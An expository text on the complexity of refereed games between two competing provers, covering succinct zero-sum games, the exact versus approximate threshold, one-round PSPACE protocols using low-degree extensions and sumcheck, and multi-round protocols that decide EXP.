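Suppose the game has N possible endings. Whatever the opponent does, the yes-prover's mixed strategy affects the outcome only through N numbers, one for each ending. Each is the probability of drawing a table that contains all the answers that ending requires from the yes-prover. By Carathéodory's theorem, some mixture of at most N + 1 tables produces the same N numbers. N and the length of each table are both exponential, so a certificate listing this mixture has exponential length. An exponential-time checker can find the no-prover's best reply by working backwards from the endings, and accept if the yes-prover still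 wins with probability at least 1/2. Exchanging the provers gives coNEXP when only the no-prover forgets.

If both provers forget, this checker no longer works, because finding the no-prover's best reply now requires searching over exponentially long tables. Such games decide at least NEXP and coNEXP, since the referee can restore either prover's memory by repeating everything that prover has heard and said.

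An upper bound follows because deciding whether x is a yes-input is an exponential-length version of a Σ₂P question. The input x is a yes-input exactly when the yes-prover has an exponentially long plan that succeeds against every exponentially long table of the no-prover. The condition for no-inputs is the same with the provers' roles exchanged, and the argument works for both ways of counting a win. Feigenbaum calls the 1995 characterization of this case "almost-tight".

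### One message each is enough for EXP

With perfect recall, the length of the game matters only if the referee needs a fixed margin:

| Length of the game | Exact threshold | Fixed error margin |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | EXP | S₂P |
| One round | EXP | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |

The one-turn result for the exact threshold comes from succinct zero-sum games. Fortnow and colleagues call a zero-sum game succinct if a Boolean circuit C computes its payoff matrix M, so that M(i, j) = C(i, j). A circuit with 2,000 input wires can describe a matrix with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ columns. A one-turn refereed game has the same form, because each prover sends one string and the referee's program computes a verdict from the two strings.

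Theorem 4.6 of the 1995 paper shows that computing the exact value of a succinct game is EXP-complete. The problem is in EXP because an exponential-time algorithm can write out the matrix and solve the linear program. Fortnow and colleagues give another proof of hardness, which starts from the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit of "and" and "or" gates with fixed inputs outputs 1.

The yes-prover names a wire and claims that it carries 1 or that it carries 0. The no-prover, without hearing the claim, names a rule, and the referee looks up the yes-prover's payoff:

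- **Equal attention.** For wires u and v, any claim about u pays −1 and any claim about v pays 1.
- **Output.** The claim that the output wire carries 0 pays −1.
- **Input.** For a particular input wire, a false claim about it pays −1.
- **Or.** If w is the "or" of u and v, the claim that w carries 1 pays −1, and the claim that u or v carries 1 pays 1.
- **And.** If w is the "and" of u and v, the no-prover picks one of them, say u. The claim that w carries 1 pays −1, and the claim that u carries 1 pays 1.

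Every other combination pays 0. The referee can turn payoffs into verdicts by letting the yes-prover win on 1 and lose on −1, and tossing a coin on 0. The yes-prover then wins with probability at least 1/2 exactly when its average payoff is at least 0.

If the circuit outputs 1, the yes-prover picks a wire uniformly at random and states its true value. This strategy's average is at least zero under every rule. The "or" rule, for example, lowers the average only if w carries 1, and then u or v also carries 1, which makes up for the loss.

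If the circuit outputs 0, suppose that some strategy of the yes-prover had an average of at least 0 against every rule:

1. By the equal-attention rule, it must name every wire equally often.
2. By the input rule, it never claims that an input carries 1 when the input carries 0.
3. By the gate rules, it can claim that a gate carries 1 only if it sometimes makes the same claim about the wires that justify it. Working up from the inputs, it therefore never claims 1 for any wire that carries 0, including the output.
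4. By the output rule, it never claims that the output carries 0 either. It therefore never names the output wire at all, which contradicts step 1.

So the no-prover can hold the yes-prover below 1/2, and the exact threshold gives the right verdict.

To reach EXP, the proof applies this game to a circuit that describes the run of an exponential-time machine. The circuit has exponentially many gates, but they follow a regular pattern, so the referee can work out from a wire's name what kind of gate feeds it and from where, without seeing the rest of the circuit. Each prover sends a name of polynomial length, receives no messages, and needs no memory.

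### Differences too small to observe

The yes-prover's chance of winning falls below 1/2 by an amount that depends on the circuit. For example, if the circuit is a single "and" gate with inputs 1 and 0, the output is 0, and the yes-prover's best strategy loses 1/11 on average, so it wins with probability 5/11. It sometimes claims that the 0 input carries 1, sometimes claims that the output carries 1, and sometimes admits that the output carries 0, so that it doesn't lose very much under any single rule.

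A deeper circuit lets the yes-prover hide its false claims better. In one example, two wires that carry 0 both feed into each of two "or" gates, whose outputs feed into two more in the same way, and so on for ten layers. Every wire carries 0, but the "or" rule allows the yes-prover to claim 1 for a gate about as often as it does for the two inputs combined. It can therefore lie very rarely about the first two wires and roughly double the rate in each layer. With these 22 wires, its probability of winning is only about 1/90,000 below 1/2. Each further layer roughly halves the difference, and the circuit for an exponential-time computation can have exponentially many layers.

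Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015), in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, analyze a matrix game that shows the same effect without a circuit. Each prover names a number from 1 to m. The yes-prover wins if the numbers are equal and loses if its own number is larger. If its number is smaller, the referee tosses a coin. The value is

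1/2 + 1/(2ᵐ⁺¹ − 2)

The value is 2/3 for m = 2 and about 0.5005 for m = 10. With 10-bit messages, the provers can choose among 1,024 numbers, and the value exceeds 1/2 by less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. If the provers swap roles, it falls below 1/2 by the same amount. Under the exact threshold, the first game counts as yes and the second as no, but a referee would need the results of more than 10⁶⁰⁰ plays to tell them apart by repeated play.

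The provers would also have to choose their messages with extremely precise probabilities. In the game with swapped roles, the no-prover could always name 1, which limits the yes-prover to exactly 1/2. Under the exact threshold, 1/2 still counts as yes, so the no-prover has to do slightly better. It must name 1 more than half the time, 2 with more than half of the remaining probability, and so on up to 1,024, which it names with positive probability below 2⁻¹⁰²³. To choose a single 10-bit message with these probabilities, it would need more than a thousand coin tosses.

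The margins in Papadimitriou's games against nature are also tiny, but they come from the coin tosses and are only exponentially small. The number game uses a single coin, and its margin is doubly exponentially small in the length of the messages because of how the provers randomize.

There is a limit to how small such margins can become. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *Patience of Matrix Games*, use the fact that the value of a matrix game is a ratio of two determinants. For a game with n rows, n columns and entries 0 or 1, their bound implies that the value is a fraction with a denominator of at most

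(n + 2)^((n + 2)/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

If n = 1,024, a value other than 1/2 must therefore differ from 1/2 by at least 10⁻¹²³⁷. An exponential-time algorithm can work with that many digits.

The paper also constructs games of this kind in which one player's only optimal strategy uses a probability of roughly 2ⁿ/n^(n/2), close to the smallest that the bound allows. A program can compute any entry of the matrix in time polynomial in the length of n, so a polynomial-time referee could run such a game. Optimal play can therefore require extreme precision outside circuit games too, even if the referee tosses no coins.

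### Estimating the value is much easier

Under a fixed margin, estimating the value with an error below 1/6 is enough. For one-turn games, this lowers the class from EXP to RG(1), which equals S₂P.

S₂P requires the prover who is right to have one message that always wins. Promise-S₂P requires this only for inputs that satisfy a stated promise. Fortnow and colleagues prove that estimating the value of a succinct game is complete for promise-S₂P. Given the game's circuit, a number u and an error 1/k, the task is to decide whether the value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k, under the promise that one of the two holds.

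One direction of the proof is immediate because an S₂P game has value 1 or 0, and any reasonable estimate of the value is enough to distinguish them. For the other direction, each prover submits a short list of messages instead of a mixed strategy, which Lipton and Young's sampling argument justifies.

The same paper gives a ZPP^NP algorithm that estimates the value and finds nearly optimal strategies. A ZPP^NP algorithm runs in randomized polynomial time and can use a subroutine for NP questions. It never gives a wrong answer, but it may report failure with small probability. Cai had already shown that S₂P lies inside ZPP^NP, though without producing the strategies.

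The algorithm lets two imaginary players learn the game by playing it repeatedly:

1. Give every possible message of the no-prover the same weight.
2. Find a message for the yes-prover that does nearly as well as possible against the current weights.
3. Multiply the weight of every no-prover message that loses to it by a fixed factor slightly below 1.
4. Return to step 2. After enough repetitions, average the strategies that each side has used.

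Suppose the no-prover has 2ᵏ possible messages and the method runs for T repetitions. Freund and Schapire showed that if step 2 finds the best reply exactly, the error is at most 3√(k ln 2 / T). For 1,000-bit messages, about 400,000 repetitions are enough to keep the error within 1/8, and each loss then reduces a message's weight by about 6%.

A polynomial-time algorithm can't store 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weights, but it can store the list of the yes-prover's previous choices. That list determines every weight, because a message's weight depends only on how many of those choices have beaten it. The algorithm uses its NP subroutine to draw messages with the right probabilities. In effect, each message holds lottery tickets in proportion to its weight, and the algorithm draws one ticket at random.

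For step 2, it samples the no-prover's messages in this way and uses NP questions to find the yes-message that beats the most of them. Finally, to rule out wrong answers, it checks whether any message on either side does noticeably better than the estimate allows, and reports failure if one does.

Removing the randomness from this algorithm may be difficult. Fortnow and colleagues show that a deterministic polynomial-time version with the same NP subroutine would imply that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve some problems in EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an NP subroutine. They consider such a result a major advance.

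The two rules therefore give one-turn games very different power. If P equaled NP, S₂P and ZPP^NP would both equal P, but exact-threshold games would still decide EXP, which provably differs from P.

Estimating the value to within a constant factor is probably harder than estimating it to within a constant additive error. The question "does every y have a z such that R(y, z) holds?", where a polynomial-time program can test R, can be turned into a game. The no-prover names y, the yes-prover names z without seeing y, and the yes-prover wins if R(y, z) holds.

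If the answer is no, the no-prover has a y that always wins, so the value is 0. If the answer is yes, the yes-prover can name a random z, which is right with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if z has 100 bits, so the value is positive. An error of 1/8 is too large to distinguish these two cases, but an estimate correct to within a factor of two is enough, because it is 0 only when the value is 0.

Such estimates can therefore be used to answer every question in Π₂P, the class of complements of Σ₂P problems. Fortnow and colleagues note that polynomial memory is enough to compute the estimates. They also prove that the estimation problem lies outside promise-S₂P unless all longer alternations of "there is" and "for every" can be reduced to two levels, which most researchers do not expect.

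## Building a one-round protocol, and why it stops at PSPACE

With a fixed error margin, a referee that receives one message from each prover can decide the problems in S₂P. If it can first send each prover a private question, the class grows to PSPACE. In a one-round game, the referee must choose all its questions before it sees any answers, so it has to use each prover's answers to check the other's.

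### Two lawyers before a judge

The model began as a problem about unreliable communication. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1990), Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz imagine a referee who consults an all-powerful adviser while an adversary alters messages between them. Some share of the messages gets through intact. If the referee repeats a question often enough, at least one answer is almost certainly genuine, but the referee doesn't know which.

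The paper, first presented in 1988, replaces the noisy line with several provers, at least one of whom is honest. It compares two such provers to lawyers who know every detail of a case and argue before a judge who has little time to study it.

An honest prover among the liars helps the referee answer NP questions. The referee asks every prover for a certificate, and if no valid one arrives, none exists, because the honest prover would have sent it. For PSPACE, the referee has two provers who disagree play an open game against each other, as in the formula game. Feige and colleagues also handle unsigned messages, which let a liar pose as the honest prover and play badly in its name. The referee then keeps a table of game positions instead of a single position, and the honest prover's moves always preserve a whole row or column of positions with the correct winner.

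They also proved that private coins do not take the referee beyond PSPACE if the liar sees the honest prover's message before sending its own. The order matters because an honest prover that always answered last could choose its bit so that the exclusive-or of all the bits was the correct answer. If the referee knew that the honest prover answered last, it could then decide any question.

Their paper left open whether a referee with private coins and a separate channel to each prover could go beyond PSPACE. Feige and Kilian addressed that question in 1997, for both one-round and many-round games.

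Gutoski notes that a one-round protocol for PSPACE with a single prover would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes above NP that includes Σ₂P and Π₂P. The protocol below, by Kol and Raz, combines Feige and Kilian's one-round method with a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for delegating computations to a single prover.

### Turning memory into a shallow circuit

The protocol works on circuits, so the first job is to turn a polynomial-memory computation into one. Take a machine whose snapshots are S bits long. For each k, let Rₖ be a table with an entry for every pair of snapshots A and B. The entry is 1 if the machine gets from A to B in at most 2ᵏ steps, and 0 otherwise. Any such run has a midpoint M, so

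Rₖ(A, B) = OR over all M of [Rₖ₋₁(A, M) AND Rₖ₋₁(M, B)]

One layer of "and" gates and S layers of "or" gates compute Rₖ from Rₖ₋₁, because combining 2ˢ bits in pairs takes S layers. A machine that halts does so within 2ˢ steps, so the table for k = S shows whether it accepts x. The circuit therefore has about S² layers, plus a few at the bottom that compute R₀ from the input x. If S = 100, the circuit has roughly 10,100 layers, and the widest have 2³⁰⁰ gates.

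The referee cannot read even one of these layers, but it can work out how gates connect from their names, because the wiring follows a simple rule.

### Spreading a table over a larger field

Suppose that a layer has only four gates, named (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and that they carry the values 1, 0, 1 and 1. The polynomial

V(a, b) = 1 − b + ab

takes those four values, and no other polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable does. It also has a value at every other pair of numbers. In arithmetic modulo 101, for example, V(2, 3) = 4. This polynomial is the low-degree extension of the table.

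If the first gate carried 0 instead of 1, the extension would be the polynomial a. The two extensions differ by (1 − a)(1 − b), which is zero only if a = 1 or b = 1, so they disagree at 10,000 of the 10,201 pairs. A referee who checked one random point of the extension would notice the change 98% of the time, compared with 25% for one random gate. In a layer with 2³⁰⁰ gates, a referee checking random gates would almost never find the changed one.

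For larger tables, each gate's name is a string of m symbols from 0 to h − 1, and the extension has m variables and degree at most h − 1 in each.

### A test at a hidden point

A prover cannot send the whole extension of a large table, because the extension can have as many coefficients as the table has entries. But the prover can send the extension's values along a line or a curve, which form a low-degree polynomial in one variable t.

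Suppose the true polynomial g has degree 3 and the field has 101 elements. A prover who wants to lie about g(0) must send a different polynomial g* of degree at most 3. As in the sumcheck protocol, g and g* agree on at most 3 points. If the referee knows the true value of g at one random point that the prover cannot predict, the referee misses the lie with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%.

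A lying prover can achieve those odds exactly by sending the polynomial g(t) + (t − 7)(t − 20)(t − 51), which equals g(t) only at t = 7, 20 and 51. If the prover knew that the referee would test the polynomial at t = 7, it could pass every time.

So the referee needs a test point that the prover doesn't know, and the true value at that point. In the ordinary sumcheck protocol, the referee hides the point by drawing it after the prover has committed, which takes a new round for every variable. In a one-round game, the referee instead draws all its test points beforehand and asks each prover for values to use in testing the other.

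### Sumcheck in a single round

The four-gate table is enough to show the method. The yes-prover claims that exactly three gates carry 1, and the no-prover denies it. Assume that the referee can evaluate V at one point without the provers' help. Let g(a) = V(a, 0) + V(a, 1), so that the number of gates carrying 1 is g(0) + g(1). For this table, g(a) = 1 + a.

Before sending anything, the referee draws two curves and two lines, with all arithmetic modulo 101:

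1. It draws a random curve C₁ of degree at most 2 with C₁(0) = 0 and C₁(1) = 1, say C₁(t) = 4t² − 3t. It secretly picks t = 5, where C₁ has the value 85.
2. It draws a random line that starts at 85, say L₁(t) = 85 + 3t. It secretly picks t = 4, where L₁ has the value 97.
3. It draws a random curve C₂ in the plane, of degree at most 2, with C₂(0) = (97, 0) and C₂(1) = (97, 1), say C₂(t) = (97 + t² − t, t²). It secretly picks t = 3, which gives the point (2, 9).
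4. It draws a random line that starts at (2, 9), say L₂(t) = (2 + t, 9 − 2t). It secretly picks t = 6, which gives the point (8, 98).

The yes-prover receives the curves and the no-prover receives the lines. Neither learns the secret choices 5, 4, 3 and 6. The yes-prover replies with the values of g along C₁ and of V along C₂:

F₁(t) = 4t² − 3t + 1 and F₂(t) = t⁴ − t³ − 5t² + 1

The no-prover replies with the values of g along L₁ and of V along L₂:

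G₁(t) = 3t + 86 and G₂(t) = −2t² + 7t + 10

The referee now works backwards from the one value it can compute alone:

| Value the referee already trusts | Reply it tests | Liar if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| V(8, 98) = 81, by its own calculation | G₂(6) = 81 | No-prover |
| G₂(0) = 10 | F₂(3) = 10 | Yes-prover |
| F₂(0) + F₂(1) = 98 | G₁(4) = 98 | No-prover |
| G₁(0) = 86 | F₁(5) = 86 | Yes-prover |

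All four checks pass, so the referee trusts F₁ and calculates F₁(0) + F₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. The yes-prover wins. The third check works because C₂ passes through (97, 0) and (97, 1). The values of V at those two points add up to g(97), and 97 is the point the referee secretly picked on L₁.

Each prover sees some evidence of the referee's choices, but it doesn't help them. The yes-prover sees the number 97 on the curve C₂. That number lies on a random line from the secret point of C₁, and a random line from any other point would have been just as likely to contain it, so all 99 possible choices of t in step 1 remain equally likely. The no-prover sees that L₂ starts at (2, 9). This point lies on a random curve, and if the referee had picked a different point on L₁, the random curve would have been just as likely to pass through (2, 9).

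If the provers could compare their questions, the protocol would fail. The yes-prover would learn that L₁ starts at 85 and could solve 4t² − 3t = 85, whose solutions are 5 and 21. It could then add a multiple of (t − 5)(t − 21) to F₁. The new polynomial would always pass the last check and could produce any total the yes-prover wanted.

Without that knowledge, a yes-prover who wants a total of 4 has to send a false F₁, which matches the true F₁ at no more than 2 of the 99 possible test points. A false F₂ matches the true F₂ at no more than 4.

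The no-prover might instead try to make an honest F₁ fail the last check by sending a G₁ with a false value at 0. But the referee tests G₁ first, at one of 100 possible points, and a false line agrees with the true one at no more than one of them. This order protects the honest prover, because the referee never tests a reply against a value it has not yet checked.

### From one layer to the next

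In a deep circuit, the referee can evaluate only the bottom layer's extension by itself. For every other layer, it has to get the value it needs from the layer below.

Number the layers from 0 at the output to d at the input, and let Vᵢ be the extension of layer i. If two gates carry u and v, their "and" is uv and their "or" is u + v − uv, so each gate is a polynomial of degree 2 in its inputs. The extension is a weighted sum of the gates in its layer. For every point z, therefore,

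Vᵢ(z) = Σ Bᵢ(z, u, v) · Vᵢ₊₁(u) · Vᵢ₊₁(v), summed over all pairs of gates u and v in layer i + 1

The factor Bᵢ depends only on the wiring. (Kol and Raz add a gate to each layer that always carries 1, which lets them write a single value u as the product u · 1.)

The sum has too many terms for the referee to compute, but Bᵢ also has a low-degree extension, so the referee can use the same method as for counting the four gates. A pair of gates has 2m coordinates, and the referee prepares one curve and one line for each coordinate. At the end, it has a random pair of points w₀ and w₁ and needs the value of Vᵢ₊₁ at both.

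If the referee checked both points separately, the number of values to check would double with every layer and reach 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 layers. Instead, the referee draws a random curve of degree at most 2 through w₀ and w₁ and asks the yes-prover for a polynomial that gives the values of Vᵢ₊₁ along the whole curve. It then secretly picks another point on the curve, zᵢ₊₁. The referee takes the values at w₀ and w₁ from the polynomial and uses the value at zᵢ₊₁ to judge whether to believe it. Checking one value in layer i therefore requires checking only one value in layer i + 1.

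The no-prover receives the point zᵢ₊₁ itself, since its replies about that layer concern only this point. The yes-prover must not learn which point the referee picked, so its replies about the layer must cover every point on the curve. These replies are therefore polynomials in two variables, one for the position on this curve and one for the position on the sumcheck curve.

None of the questions depends on an answer, so the referee can use its coins to choose every curve, line and point, from the output layer down to the input layer, and send each prover all of its questions in one message.

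The final point, z_d, belongs to the input layer, which consists of x and some padding. The referee knows x, so it can calculate by itself the value V_d(z_d), in time slightly more than linear in the length of x. It then checks the replies in reverse order, from the input layer up to the output.

### Where a lie comes to light

Suppose the circuit outputs 0 but the yes-prover claims it outputs 1. If every polynomial the yes-prover sent were true, the referee would calculate 0, so at least one is false.

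The yes-prover could start by falsifying a polynomial about the layer just below the output. To make the false values there look right, it would need false values in the next layer down, and so on to the input layer, where its polynomial has to match a number that the referee has calculated from x. If the yes-prover stops lying at a higher layer, its lowest false polynomial has to match a value that the referee has derived from true replies further down. The referee therefore always checks the lowest false polynomial against a true value, and the same holds for a dishonest no-prover.

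The referee stops at the first conflict between two replies and rules against the prover whose reply it was testing. This ruling is correct because one prover is honest and the referee had already checked the value it tested that reply against.

Stopping there also keeps the error small. A lying prover can win only by passing the test on its lowest false polynomial, because it loses immediately if it fails. The chance of a wrong verdict is therefore no larger for 10,000 layers than for one. In the ordinary sumcheck protocol, a lying prover gets another chance to escape detection with each variable, so the error bound grows with the number of variables.

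A liar gains nothing by seeing all its questions before deciding where to lie, because each test point stays uniformly random given everything the liar has seen. The proof also uses the other prover's honesty. If that prover's replies are all true, the position of the lowest lie depends only on the liar's own questions and coins, so it is independent of the test point.

Kol and Raz choose the field so that any false polynomial passes its test with probability at most 1/log s, where s is the circuit's size and the logarithm is base 2. For a circuit of size 2¹⁰⁰, gate names are strings of 16 symbols, each with 100 possible values. The field has about 192 million elements, and a false polynomial passes with probability at most 1%.

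The total length of the messages is d times a fixed power of log s. For a machine with polynomial memory, d is about S² and log s is proportional to S, so this length is polynomial. The referee must also evaluate Bᵢ, the extension of the wiring, at one point per layer. Kol and Raz cite a lemma from Rothblum's doctoral thesis that gives circuits for which this evaluation is easy. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a one-round refereed game with a fixed error margin.

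### Judging any one-round game in polynomial memory

The protocol's messages grow with the depth of the circuit. A circuit for an exponential-time machine can have exponentially many layers, so the same protocol would need exponentially long messages to reach EXP. Kol and Raz shorten the messages by adding rounds. No one-round protocol with a fixed margin can reach EXP unless PSPACE equals EXP, because polynomial memory is enough to decide any such game.

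Feige and Kilian proved this with an algorithm that guesses a strategy entry by entry and reads each entry only once. Gutoski calls their algorithm complicated and highly specialized. His own algorithm, designed for teams of provers, uses the same kind of repeated play as the algorithm for one-turn games, which puts a weight on every message.

In a one-round game, the matching choice would be to put a weight on every pure strategy, but there can be doubly exponentially many of those. Gutoski instead gives the yes-prover's answers separate weights for each question, so there are only exponentially many weights. With one prover on each side, the no-prover's best reply is easy to find because the no-prover can choose the best answer to each of its questions separately. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each yes-prover answer to a question by 1 − εq, where q is how often that answer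 loses to the no-prover's reply when the referee asks that question.

If the yes-prover has A possible answers to each question, both provers' average strategies after T repetitions come within

ε + ln(A) / (εT)

of the best guarantee. For answers of 1,000 bits and ε = 1/16, about 177,000 repetitions bring the error down to 1/8, which is small enough to tell a value of 2/3 from one of 1/3. The number of possible *questions* does not appear in the formula. The error on each question counts only in proportion to the probability that the referee asks it, and those probabilities add up to 1.

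The table of weights is still too large to store. With 1,000-bit questions and answers, it has 2²⁰⁰⁰ entries. But the algorithm can update all the entries in parallel, and it can add 2ᴺ numbers in N layers by combining them in pairs. As a circuit, the calculation has exponential size but only polynomial depth, because it repeats polynomially many times and each repetition needs polynomially many layers.

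Polynomial memory is enough to evaluate such a circuit, by a general result that Gutoski credits to Borodin (1977). Like the depth-first search of an open game, the evaluation stores only the path to the current gate and recomputes any earlier weight it needs again. The referee's coins and verdicts are at the bottom of the circuit, and the evaluation obtains them by running the referee.

So RG(2) equals PSPACE, and both halves of the proof use circuits of exponential size and polynomial depth. The protocol lets a referee check such a circuit with help from two provers, and the algorithm decides which prover wins a one-round game by evaluating such a circuit.

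### Where the upper bound gives way

The argument depends on the margin being fixed. The smallest workable number of repetitions, T, grows in proportion to 1/ε², so a margin of 2⁻ⁿ would require about 4ⁿ repetitions and a circuit of exponential depth. This is consistent with the earlier result that even one-turn games decide EXP under the exact threshold.

The PSPACE limit also depends on each side being a single prover. One round with two yes-provers who cannot talk to each other, and no opponent, is enough for all of NEXP. Gutoski shows that the class falls back to PSPACE if teammates may coordinate more freely, using any joint strategy in which neither one's answer, taken alone, reveals anything about the other's question. This holds even when two such teams compete. The extra freedom weakens the referee because a dishonest team can exploit it too.

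With more than one round, the probabilities of the referee's questions no longer add up to 1, which is what limited the total error in the one-round case. Suppose that the yes-prover gives a 1,000-bit answer and the referee then asks it another question. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible first answers has its own information set, and the prover can make sure of reaching any one of them by giving that answer. The bound on the error can therefore become exponentially large. Gutoski gives the lack of a better bound as the reason his method stops at one round. The exact class for three turns, or any larger fixed number, was still open when he wrote.

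Extra rounds do not always cause this difficulty. Gutoski and Wu (2010), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, study games in which the referee exchanges messages with the yes-prover for polynomially many rounds, then does the same with the no-prover, and never returns to the yes-prover. These games also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, even though the questions to the no-prover may depend on everything the yes-prover has said. One-round games are a special case, because the referee can draw both questions at the start and ask them one after the other.

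A game with a fixed margin can go beyond PSPACE only if each prover's answers influence what the referee later asks the other. If the questions to one prover never depend on the other's answers, the referee can finish with that prover before turning to the other, and the result of Gutoski and Wu then places the game in PSPACE.

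## Adding rounds until the protocol decides EXP

With more than one round, the referee no longer has to ask about every layer of a circuit. It can compare the provers' answers about a few layers, find roughly where they start to differ, and ask about that region next. The final round then needs to cover only a few layers, even if the circuit has exponentially many. Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP uses extra rounds this way.

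### States too large to send

If a machine's snapshots are short, two provers can settle a dispute over 2¹⁰⁰ steps in the open, much as in the open game for PSPACE. They compare their snapshots at the midpoint of the run, then repeat this on the half in dispute, about 100 times in all. But a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps can also fill about 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells, and its snapshots are then too long for a prover to send or the referee to read.

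The referee could ask about single cells instead. A cell's content after each step depends only on what that cell and its two neighbors held before it. Provers who disagree about a cell after t steps must therefore disagree about at least one of those three cells after t − 1 steps. But following the disagreement back to the input one step at a time could take 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

Halving the run doesn't work with single cells, because a cell can depend on about 2¹⁰⁰ cells from 2⁹⁹ steps earlier, and the referee doesn't know which one to ask about. The honest prover can't point out a false one either, because the liar hasn't committed to a whole snapshot and can give the true content of any cell the honest prover names.

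To halve the run, the referee needs a short value that depends on the whole snapshot. It can use a fingerprint, which is the value of the snapshot's low-degree extension at one random point. Two different snapshots have different fingerprints at almost every point. But a prover who knows the point can send the true fingerprint and still defend a false snapshot, so the referee has to hide the point inside a line or curve, as in the one-round protocol.

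### A search with fingerprints

Take a machine with four memory cells that counts in binary, starting from 0000 and adding 1 at each step. After eight steps it holds 1000, but the yes-prover claims that it holds 1001. The yes-prover's account is correct up to 0101 after five steps and then skips to 0111. (Four cells are few enough to send, but the search works the same way for 2¹⁰⁰.)

The cells, from left to right, are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The true content after six steps, 0110, has the extension a + b − 2ab, while the false content, 0111, has a + b − ab.

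For each step it asks about, the referee draws a random line and secretly picks a point on it. The yes-prover receives the line and replies with a polynomial for the values along it. The no-prover receives the point and replies with a single value. The search goes as follows:

1. The referee asks about step 4. Both provers have the same content in mind, so their values match at the secret point. The disagreement arises between steps 4 and 8.
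2. The referee asks about step 6, using the line (t − 3, 2t − 7) and the secret position t = 5, which is the point (2, 3). The yes-prover sends −2t² + 16t − 31, which equals 100 at t = 5. The no-prover sends 94. The disagreement arises between steps 4 and 6.
3. The referee asks about step 5, and the values match. The provers therefore part ways between steps 5 and 6.

The yes-prover's false polynomial in step 2 of the search gives the true value at only two of the 101 positions, t = 3 and t = 54. At either position, the provers would have appeared to agree about a step on which they differ.

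### The search on a circuit

Kol and Raz run this search on the layers of a circuit, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. For a circuit of depth d and a game of r rounds, let k be twice d^(1/r), rounded up before doubling. The first r − 1 rounds narrow down the range of layers in dispute:

1. The referee picks k layers spread evenly over the range. For each one, it sends the yes-prover a random curve of degree at most 2 and the no-prover a secret point on that curve.
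2. The yes-prover replies with a polynomial for each curve, and the no-prover with a value for each point.
3. The referee compares the replies at the secret points. It finds two neighboring layers in its selection such that the provers agree on the lower one and disagree on the upper one, and these become the ends of the new range.

Such a pair always exists because the provers disagree about the output, and if they also disagree about the input layer, the referee can compute the correct value from x and end the game.

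Each search round shrinks the range by a factor of at least k/2, so at most about k layers remain for the last round. The referee then runs the one-round protocol on those layers, starting from the value the provers agreed on instead of one it calculates from x. The agreed value must be true because one of the provers is honest. The referee works upwards to calculate the value at the top of the range and checks which prover gave that value.

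A single prover has no opponent, so the verifier cannot search for a point where two provers disagree. In the single-prover protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the verifier goes through the circuit's layers one at a time, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the depth.

### What a liar learns along the way

A lying prover can't work out the referee's secret points from the questions alone, even though the later tests reuse some of the curves and points from earlier questions. In the one-round protocol, a prover sees all of its questions at once and still learns nothing about the secret points from them. In the many-round protocol, it sees only some of those questions.

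The referee's choice of the next range reveals something, because it depends on whether the replies matched. If the yes-prover sends a false polynomial about some layer and the referee then searches below that layer, the yes-prover learns that the secret point was not one of the few places where its polynomial was right. For a circuit of size 2¹⁰⁰ and the field of about 192 million elements used in the one-round example, this rules out at most 3,168 positions.

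A lying yes-prover can also win by luck. If its false polynomial happens to be correct at the secret point, the provers appear to agree about that layer. The polynomial is still false elsewhere, and if the last round uses those other values, the referee may rule against the honest no-prover. With the numbers above, each false polynomial has less than a 1 in 60,000 chance of being correct at the secret point, provided that the referee rejects polynomials whose degree is too high. The no-prover has no such chance in the search, because it sends single values and a false value never matches an honest reply.

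When several layers show a disagreement, the referee should follow the one closest to the input. The yes-prover then gets only one chance per round for a useful lucky match, at its lowest false polynomial. If that polynomial fails to match, the new range lies below it, and lucky matches higher up don't help. If the referee followed the disagreement closest to the output, the yes-prover could falsify every layer in the round and benefit from a lucky match at any of them. In a two-round game on a circuit with 2⁴⁰ layers, the referee asks about roughly two million layers at once, so at least one lucky match would be almost certain.

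Errors therefore add up over the rounds, but slowly. In this example, nineteen search rounds contribute about 0.03% and the tests in the last round about 0.5%. Kol and Raz state a bound of 1/log s for any number of rounds. For a circuit of size s = 2¹⁰⁰, that bound is 1%, so the total here is below it.

### Trading rounds for bits

Altogether, a game of r rounds on a circuit of size s and depth d exchanges

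d^(1/r) · polylog(s) bits,

where polylog(s) stands for some fixed power of log s. For a circuit of depth 2⁴⁰, the first factor falls quickly as the number of rounds grows:

| Rounds r | d^(1/r) | Layers the referee asks about in all rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10¹² | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 32 | 512 |
| 20 | 4 | 160 |
| 40 | 2 | 160 |

Going from one round to four reduces the total number of layers by a factor of about a billion per round. Going from 20 to 40 doesn't reduce the total, because the referee asks about roughly half as many layers in each round but plays twice as many rounds. The game still takes somewhat less work, since a layer in the last round takes more work than a layer in the search. If s = 2¹⁰⁰, each layer in the last round needs 32 curves for the sumcheck and about as many lines, whereas a search round uses one curve and one point per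 layer.

Once d^(1/r) is no larger than log s, the other factor dominates and further rounds save little. Reaching that point takes about log d / log log s rounds, which is six for a circuit of depth 2⁴⁰ and size 2¹⁰⁰.

### From deep circuits to EXP

A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps can be turned into a circuit that uses a few layers per step to compute each snapshot of the machine from the previous one. Each snapshot has at most about 2¹⁰⁰ cells, so the circuit has roughly 2²⁰⁰ gates, or somewhat more, but its depth is only a little over 2¹⁰⁰. With about a hundred rounds, the referee needs to ask about only a handful of layers per round. The length of its messages is a fixed power of log s, where s is the number of gates, and log s is a little over 200.

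A problem in EXP has circuits whose size s and depth d are 2 raised to a polynomial in n, so log s and log d are polynomial in n. Setting r to log d makes d^(1/r) equal to 2, so polynomially many rounds and bits are enough.
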